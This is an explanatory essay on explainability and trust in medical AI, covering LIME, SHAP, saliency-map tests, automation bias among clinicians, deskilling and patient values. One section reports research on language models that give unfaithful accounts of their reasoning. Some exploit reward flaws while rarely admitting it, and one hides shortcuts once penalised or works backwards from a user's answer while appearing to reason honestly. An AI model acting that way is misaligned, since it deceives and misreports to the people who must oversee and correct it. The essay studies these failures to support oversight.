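In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw LIME highlight the snowy patches, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

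LIME can show that a program relies on snow in a photograph because snow is easy to see and remove as a patch. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that LIME could not explain a program that calls photographs "retro" because of their brown tint, since the tint covers every patch.

### SHAP: dividing up the prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a sum of contributions. They proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides the output using a game theory rule for sharing winnings among cooperating players. SHAP adds the factors one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages each factor's changes over every possible order.

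For the patient with a fever and a cough, there are two orders. To keep the example simple, a symptom that the program hasn't yet added counts as absent:

| Order | Change from fever | Change from cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 10 points | 60 points |
| Cough first | 50 points | 20 points |
| Average | 30 points | 40 points |

The contributions add up exactly, since 10 + 30 + 40 = 80. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy, which LIME's explanation lacked because its sum was 75.6. They also require that a missing factor contribute nothing, and that a factor's contribution never fall when the model changes so that the factor matters more. They prove that only one way of dividing the prediction meets all three requirements.

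The proof doesn't guarantee that SHAP's explanation answers a doctor's question. In another black box, a fever might always add 30 points and a cough 40. SHAP gives the same explanation for both models, but if the patient's fever goes away, the new model's output drops to 50% and the original's to 30%. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a mathematical result that widely used methods of this kind, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. The research behind that result also found that methods designed for one specific question can do much better.

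SHAP also needs a way to fill in unknown factors, because most models can't run with missing values. In principle, it averages the prediction over patients who share the factors already added. Common approximations treat the factors as independent, so a program that explains the prediction for an 84-year-old woman may average over 84-year-olds who are pregnant. The black box wasn't trained on such patients, but its predictions for them can affect the explanation of hers. Approximations are hard to avoid. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact values is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast enough in general when there are many factors.

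### Saliency maps and the randomisation tests

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels with the most effect on the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* described an early version in 2013. For each pixel, the program calculates how steeply the network's score for a label such as pneumonia would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If the score were 3 × pixel A + 0.1 × pixel B, the map would show A as 30 times as important as B. Training uses the same kind of slope but calculates it for weights instead of pixels.

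Raw maps look speckled, so researchers invented variations. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes as a blank image gradually changes into the actual one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces sharp outlines. Grad-CAM works with the network's last image-processing layer and marks broad regions.

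A saliency map that sharply outlines a bird looks like good evidence that the network recognised the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether such maps reflect what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map each time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change. In the second, they trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the false labels but could only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

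Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM, whose maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The map's positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original ones, but a person could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised several layers. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture and uses no trained network.

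A doctor who judged these maps by eye could therefore accept an outline of a tumour as the reason for a diagnosis even if the network was guessing. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that whether a method passes the randomisation test depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the right one and passed. Researchers still use the test on new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but passing it shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and the map could still mark the wrong pixels.

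### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

Four years later, Adebayo and other colleagues tested explanations on the problem that matters most for safety, a shortcut the user doesn't know about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), they planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital's tag, which they put on the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, a pattern of stripes, and a slight blur of the background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class associated with it, and as sound if the share was below 10%.

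Since they knew what the faulty network relied on, they also knew what the ideal map would show, which was the tag and nothing else. They then measured how closely the real maps of tagged hand X-rays resembled the ideal one, where 1 means identical:

| Method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
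| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps of the faulty network marked the tag, but the maps of the sound network also marked it to a lesser extent, so a developer who saw the tag marked could not be sure the network was using it. The maps also gave no useful warning when the X-rays had no tag, and none of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

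They then asked 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds, and told only some of them which shortcuts to look for. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With no explanation, the median rating of a faulty classifier was 4. With explanations, the median among participants who had not been warned was 3, so they were less enthusiastic but did not reject it. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that tests whether a network responds to a concept the user specifies, such as stripes.

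Explanations worked better in the wolf experiment partly because the students could guess that snow was irrelevant as soon as they saw it. DeGrave and colleagues also used heatmaps to identify possible shortcuts in the COVID-19 networks, but they had to edit the X-rays to confirm them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts after all. Even so, a hospital can't treat a reassuring heatmap as evidence that there is no shortcut.

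### The dispute over approximate explanations

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) calls what doctors get from these methods "ersatz understanding". The explaining program is fitted to the black box's outputs and has no access to the reasons behind them, so doctors may feel they understand the black box better when they don't. Changing a few pixels can also produce a completely different explanation. After an accident, an approximate explanation may mislead investigators, particularly if the system has several opaque parts, each with its own approximate explanation.

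Babic and colleagues also think a legal requirement to explain black boxes could do harm. Developers would have to avoid models that are hard to approximate, which may be the most accurate ones for images and genetic data. They would rather have regulators demand clinical trials for riskier devices. But they make an exception for decisions that involve fairness. If a program decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, because people should know the rules in advance.

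In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors justified trust in a decision about an individual patient or protect patients from bias. They prefer thorough validation. A heatmap can mark part of a lung without showing whether the network responded to a shadow, the edge of a rib or the image quality there. The doctor has to guess, and will probably guess something that makes medical sense. Ghassemi still recommended using explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases, in a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

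In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue that these explanations can be useful even though they are approximations. Scientists learn from idealised models that are false in places, and people act on one another's explanations, which often misdescribe how the speaker reached a decision. They argue that doctors need functional understanding, the ability to predict how the output would change if the patient were different. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved this ability, and another in which radiologists who saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the black box's output.

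Functional understanding is a reasonable goal because researchers can measure it, but an explanation can be accurate in one sense without providing it. In the flu example, a doctor who subtracts SHAP's 30 points for fever will expect the estimate to fall to 50% when the fever goes away. LIME's first formula gives 39%. The right answer is 30%, which she could get by deleting the fever from the record and running the black box again. Babic and colleagues recommend letting users do this, and it requires no approximation. It becomes impractical only when she doesn't know which of a hundred factors to change, and then she can use even a rough list to decide where to start.

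The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Babic and colleagues agree that researchers can use approximate explanations to find hypotheses worth testing. Oh's defence is about scientific research, where a misleading explanation wastes an experiment and further tests can correct it. Hatherley and colleagues say explanations are not a complete solution, and would combine them with information about a system's training data, known weaknesses and record of reliability. The two sides still disagree about explanations for a doctor who has one patient and no time for an experiment. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also defend explanations against their critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. However, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still found them unstable, inconsistent with one another and poorly tested in clinics.

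### Requiring explanations to agree

Several explanation methods used together might be trustworthy even if no single one is. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose checking for consistency in two stages, because the correct explanation is usually not available for comparison.

First, each method has to be robust by itself. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Guided backpropagation failed the second half of this requirement when it drew nearly the same map for trained and random networks. Only methods that pass go on to the second stage, in which they explain the same output and the user compares the results. Schuster and Boge write the condition roughly as

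distance between explanation 1 and explanation 2 < tolerance

after converting both to the same form, such as a heatmap. The methods should also disagree when they explain clearly different outputs, since two methods that always mark the middle of the picture would agree about everything.

Few current explanation methods would pass Schuster and Boge's test. They cite a comparison in which no method was fully stable under small changes to the input, and studies in which LIME and SHAP rarely agreed. They leave the tolerance to be set for each use, so a hospital would have to decide how much disagreement to accept.

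Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when they share a flaw. LIME and SHAP both rank cough above fever for the flu patient, but both express the prediction as a sum, so neither shows that the two symptoms matter mostly in combination. Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations may all be wrong, so their test is better at rejecting explanations than at confirming them.

### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

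A language model can explain its answers in words without a second program. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model processes its earlier words as it produces each new one. But the network's internal calculations also affect the answer, and the text may leave out factors that mattered.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured how often models' stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a flaw that let it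 score highly without solving them. It learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but on most of the tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Katie Matton and colleagues ran a medical version of this test, also in 2025. They used a second language model to change one detail of a patient's case at a time in medical exam questions, and measured how much each change affected the answer. Some of the model's written explanations were misleading about which clinical evidence had influenced it. A doctor could check that every sentence in such an explanation was medically correct and still not learn that the answer depended on something else.

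The rate of omission depends heavily on the test. Another team in 2025 asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is larger than another and then whether it is smaller, and counted how often a model gave contradictory answers with a plausible argument for each. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that models had more difficulty hiding their reasoning on tasks too hard to solve without writing out the steps. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may have to write out a long dose calculation. If so, its written reasoning should show more about how it reached the dose than about how it reached a diagnosis it could make at once.

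Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of its shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

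The same problem could arise in medicine. If developers rewarded a model for reasoning that doctors approve of, it might learn to write approved reasons for diagnoses it reached in some other way. Doctors' approval would then be poor evidence that the model had reached its diagnosis for the reasons it gave.

### Reading a network's internal features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what happens inside a network. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the activity of the first as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They look at the text that activates a feature most strongly, name the feature, and then strengthen or suppress it to see whether the output changes as they would expect from the name.

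In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose disturbed vision. The researchers found active features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight, although the model had not named the condition. When they suppressed these features, the model suggested a different symptom. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map gives, because the researchers changed the answer by altering an intermediate step they had identified.

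The study also found that the model misdescribed its own reasoning. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one. In another test, a user suggested an answer to a calculation that was too hard for the model. Its written steps looked like an honest attempt, but the features showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to choose an intermediate result that fit.

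These accounts are far from complete. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. When they replaced parts of the network with the more readable substitute meant to describe them, the result produced the same next word as the original only about half the time. Faster computers may not solve this. Oh cites proofs that finding a short, faithful description of a network's internal steps is typically NP-hard, like computing exact SHAP values.

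Internal features can still help with the kind of search that users of saliency maps failed at. In another experiment in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team without that access did not. However, the successful teams also searched the training data, so features alone do not explain their success. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that such features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler method, which looks for one known pattern in the network's activity.

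Hatherley and colleagues call this research promising for medicine. Researchers can show that a particular feature influenced a particular answer, as in the pre-eclampsia case. They can't yet rule out the influence of a hospital's tag or a patient's postcode, because the feature responsible may be in the part of the network that nobody has described.

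## Whether a clinician can catch a black box's mistakes

Defenders and critics of black boxes often rely on the same safeguard, a doctor who reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Holm was comfortable with AI that reads mammograms partly because a doctor checks the answer, and Durán and Jongsma want trained physicians to deliberate about a system's results before they treat anyone. The safeguard fails if the doctor accepts an output that her own judgement or other evidence should have overruled. Automation bias is the tendency to do this. The definition Hatherley cites covers errors of commission, such as following a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

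### Disagreement without reasons

Suppose a specialist recommends one treatment and a neural network recommends another. She can't ask the network for its reasons, as she could a colleague, so it isn't clear how much its recommendation should change her mind. Hatherley discusses this as the reconciliation problem.

Computational reliabilism suggests an answer, which is to defer to whichever of the two is more reliable. Suppose the question is yes or no, the doctor is right 85% of the time, the machine is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. For 1,000 patients, this gives:

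| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| Doctor wrong | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The doctor and the machine disagree about 220 patients, and the machine is right about 135 of them, or 61%. If the doctor always defers, she will be right about 900 patients, 50 more than on her own, but she will give up 85 correct answers. If she could tell which disagreements she was right about, she would be right about 985 patients.

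Cases that are hard for doctors are often hard for machines too, so their errors overlap. If both are wrong on 60 patients instead of 15, they disagree on only 130, and the machine is right in 90 of those cases, or 69%. Deferring to the machine when they disagree is then more likely to be correct, but their agreement is less reliable. A shared answer is now wrong about 7% of the time, compared with about 2% when the errors were independent.

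Private knowledge can reverse the advice. A patient may tell his doctor that he stopped taking his tablets last week, which his record doesn't show. Suppose that for patients like him the machine is right only 70% of the time and the doctor 90%. With independent errors, the general rule for a yes-or-no question is

odds that the machine is right in a disagreement = machine's odds of being right ÷ doctor's odds of being right

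The machine's odds of being right are 70 to 30 and the doctor's are 90 to 10, so when they disagree, the machine has only about a 21% chance of being right. The doctor should usually keep her own answer, even though the machine is more accurate for patients in general.

Hatherley objects to simple deference because hospitals rarely know whether the clinician or the system is more reliable. The answer depends on which patients they count, as does the reliability of dose-AI. He adds that claims of machines outperforming experts have typically turned out, on closer scrutiny, to be exaggerated or misleading.

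### What wrong advice does to good doctors

The table also assumes that the doctor reaches her answer before she sees the machine's. In practice she often sees the machine's answer first, and it can change what she sees in the scan. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

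| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. This matters for anyone who treats the doctor as a backup, like the separate dose limit on a chemotherapy program. Suppose a machine is wrong about 100 patients in 1,000. A doctor who is right 82% of the time should miss about 18 of those mistakes if her errors are independent of the machine's. At the rate in the experiment, she would miss about 55.

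The experiment used no real AI product, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so the figures may not carry over to a hospital. Wrong advice had a much smaller effect in a study of prescribing cited by *Beyond Time Saved*, in which clinicians abandoned a correct initial decision in about 5% of cases after seeing erroneous automated advice. One possible reason for the difference is that those clinicians had already made up their minds. Another is that a doctor can check a dose in a reference book but can't check the meaning of a shadow on a scan that way. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

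### Doctors and language models

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use a language model in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

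*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors would follow a language model's wrong advice. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

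Doctors with the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, although nobody had told them to follow the model. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed set contained errors in only half of the cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on the cases with errors.

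People may not notice when AI makes their diagnoses less accurate. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and got worse for 26. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than the remaining students did, so they could tell that it had changed their answers but apparently not whether the change was for the better.

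*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found less cause for concern. To check whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes, researchers trained a program to distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. The program did hardly better than guessing. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it gives little evidence of whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake, because a doctor who lets one wrong suggestion through in a hundred would leave no pattern in the notes.

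The experiments with planted errors may even overstate how well clinicians catch mistakes. The Pakistani doctors saw a mistake in half their cases, which gave them repeated chances to become suspicious. A doctor whose system is wrong once in 200 cases gets little practice at catching errors and has good reason to trust the system. These trials can't show how well she would catch the rare, serious errors that matter most.

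### Whether seeing the workings helps

Véliz and colleagues call it an open empirical question whether black boxes make people more complacent than other systems do. They wonder whether transparency might offer some protection against this, because a clinician who can retrace a recommendation can be held more accountable for her decision. Later experiments have tested part of this idea.

The largest test of whether clinicians can catch a model's mistakes is a 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, then one with advice from an imaginary colleague.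 Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Sound model | 75.9% |
| Sound model with heatmaps | 77.4% |
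| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by far more than the sound one raised it. Without heatmaps, the gains and losses would cancel out if the biased model were used for about one patient in five. The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and the confidence interval for that improvement ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore still possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

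*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a smaller experiment in which heatmaps also added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap could easily be due to chance.

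These explanations were post hoc, so a defender of interpretable models could say that they failed because they were approximations. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested models that people could read. They asked members of the public to estimate the prices of New York flats using a formula's predictions. Some participants also saw the formula's workings, including the $350,000 it added for every bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

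In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a formula with only two factors were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with a black box did, although everyone would have done better on ordinary flats by accepting them. For a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula gave a price that was far too high, and people who could see how it reached that price corrected it less than those who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

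Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the readable formula were no longer worse at correcting the model's errors. In a fourth, some participants saw a notice that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and the disadvantage of the readable formula essentially disappeared.

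Laypeople guessing prices online differ greatly from doctors treating patients, and a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous may spot a wrong graph more easily than a layperson spots a wrong price for a bathroom. But the researchers could see from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms, so they knew which flat it would misprice. Caruana and colleagues similarly found the asthma pattern by studying the model at leisure before anyone used it. Readable models seem better suited to this kind of inspection than to helping a busy user notice one bad prediction.

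None of these experiments tests the accountability that Véliz and colleagues had in mind. A doctor who must sign for her decision and defend it to colleagues might examine a readable model more carefully than an anonymous participant does. So far, though, transparency has generally not helped people notice a model's errors.

### Warnings, training and second opinions

The message about the odd flat told people when to be careful without explaining the model, and a more recent trial did something similar for doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along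 with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Each rating averaged the scores of three language models from different families.

Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This promising result fits the arithmetic of disagreement, since a rating for each case is closer to the odds a doctor needs than an overall accuracy figure is. But the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Also, researchers had planted the errors. Other language models may be much better at spotting a planted error than one they would have made themselves, just as independently written programs often fail on the same inputs. If all three models share the mistake, the light will be green and the doctor may trust a wrong answer more than she would have without the light.

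There is less evidence for training. All the doctors in both Pakistani trials had taken a course, so neither trial shows what training adds. The earlier trial does show that doctors were still vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes recent work in which language models seemed to help more when doctors had training in AI, but training that helps doctors benefit from good advice may not help them reject bad advice. Schmidt and Blatt would have certifiers examine users' training, which would require a test that includes wrong outputs.

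Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, propose that the machine give a second opinion on the physician's diagnosis, and that she can consult another physician if it disagrees. In the example of 1,000 patients, the second physician would see the 220 cases of disagreement. If he is also right 85% of the time and his errors are independent of the first physician's and the machine's, he will settle 187 of them correctly. That brings the total number of correct diagnoses to 952, compared with 900 for the machine alone.

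Two doctors with the same training rarely make independent errors. If the second doctor is right about only half of the patients the first got wrong, but is still right 85% of the time overall, the total number of correct judgments falls to about 910, a small gain for 220 extra consultations. The rule also doesn't help patients when the first doctor and the machine make the same mistake.

It also depends on the first doctor committing to a diagnosis before she sees the machine's answer. Kempt and Nagel foresee that some physicians will ask the machine first and fit their diagnosis to its answer. If that leads a doctor to accept half of the 85 mistakes she would have caught, about 42 cases never go to a colleague. Kempt and Nagel suggest a system that responds only after the doctor enters a diagnosis, along with an appeal to doctors' ethics. The software seems safer, since the doctors in these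 experiments were presumably already trying to get the answer right.

No trial has compared these remedies, but the evidence so far suggests that a hospital would do best to have doctors record their own answer before seeing the program's, and to give them warnings specific to each case. It should test those warnings on mistakes its own system has made. A second doctor helps most when the two tend to make different mistakes, but the extra reading costs money, which is a problem for hospitals that buy these programs to save money. In the Swedish mammography trial, for example, the program partly replaced the second radiologist.

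### Loss of skill

All of these remedies require a doctor who could have reached the right answer by herself. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes several ways regular use of AI could undermine that ability. Deskilling is losing a skill the doctor already has. Never-skilling is failing to develop a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it to a trainee. Mis-skilling is learning bad habits from the AI's mistakes.

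The best-known evidence of deskilling is from Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of patients tend to prevent more cancers. In late 2021 the centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

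| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, program off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, program on | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall in unaided examinations (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without the program.

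The fall in adenoma detection may have had other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, almost twice as many as in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The patients in the unaided group were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The study also had no comparison group of centres that never used the program.

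The last row of the table shows that doctors using the program found somewhat fewer adenomas than they used to find alone, though the difference could be chance. This adds to the doubt, because if the only change had been doctors growing careless without the program, they should have found at least as many with it. Either the program made up for only part of their inattention, or the patients and the workload had changed for everyone. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

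If the fall is real, it also affects how to interpret trials of such programs. Before the program was introduced, the same doctors found adenomas in a larger share of patients than they later did with its help. Someone who compared only the last two rows would miss this and credit the program with finding adenomas in an extra 2.9% of patients.

A longer study in Japan found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one centre for three years, with the program installed in half of the examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. The study involved 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Those who had found many adenomas before the program arrived continued to improve in the rooms without it, and the others stayed about the same. The study covered only one centre and was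 not a randomised trial either, but its length makes it a fairer test of lost skill than a three-month study.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the rooms without the program. The letter suggests that the program draws doctors' attention to tiny, harmless growths and away from dangerous ones. Matching can miss differences between patients, so more people with cancer may have ended up in the rooms without the program. Still, a program could raise the number of adenomas that doctors find, which is the usual measure of their skill, while making them worse at finding dangerous growths.

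Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in turn. In the meantime, a clinic can check on its own staff by switching the program off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, and keeping a separate count of the large adenomas and cancers its doctors find unaided.

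## What doctors owe patients, and what the law requires

Even if a hospital's black box is reliable for its own patients and its doctors know when to overrule it, some critics would still object, because they think a doctor owes her patients more than correct answers. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no movement towards one over time. They complain that many arguments treat any use of a black box as if it left the whole decision to the machine. The strength of these objections often depends on how much the doctor and patient still decide for themselves.

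### Value judgements inside a recommendation

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer can choose between two treatments. With the stronger one she would live for about 24 months, ten of them with severe side effects. With the milder one she would live for about 18 months, two of them with severe side effects. The better choice depends on how much a month of severe side effects is worth to her. Call this w, where 1 means that such a month is as good as any other and 0 means that it is worth nothing. Then

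value of the stronger treatment = 14 + 10w

value of the milder treatment = 16 + 2w

The stronger treatment is better for her if w is above 0.25. If she would endure a great deal to see a grandchild born, she might set w at 0.8, which makes the stronger treatment worth 22 good months and the milder one 17.6. If she dreads spending her last year in hospital, she might set w at 0.1, which makes the stronger treatment worth 15 good months and the milder one 16.2.

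A program that always recommends the treatment with the longest survival in effect gives no weight to suffering, whoever the patient is. Watson for Oncology, for example, ranked treatments by how long patients survived free of disease. A program trained on doctors' past choices reflects whatever weight those doctors gave to suffering, which nobody wrote down. Véliz and colleagues point out that when a black box recommends a course of chemotherapy, the doctor and patient have little way of telling what it assumes about pain or long life.

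Durán and Jongsma reply that the threat to patients' autonomy comes from a lack of choice, not from opacity. A readable program could impose the same judgement. A points card built to maximise survival would recommend the stronger treatment to everyone, without showing that someone had chosen survival as the goal. But their remedy, a ranked list of treatments, is incomplete, because a ranking depends on w as much as a single recommendation does. The woman needs the forecasts of months of life and months of severe side effects that the ranking is based on. A black box can supply these, and she can apply her own w to them even if no one knows how the network made them.

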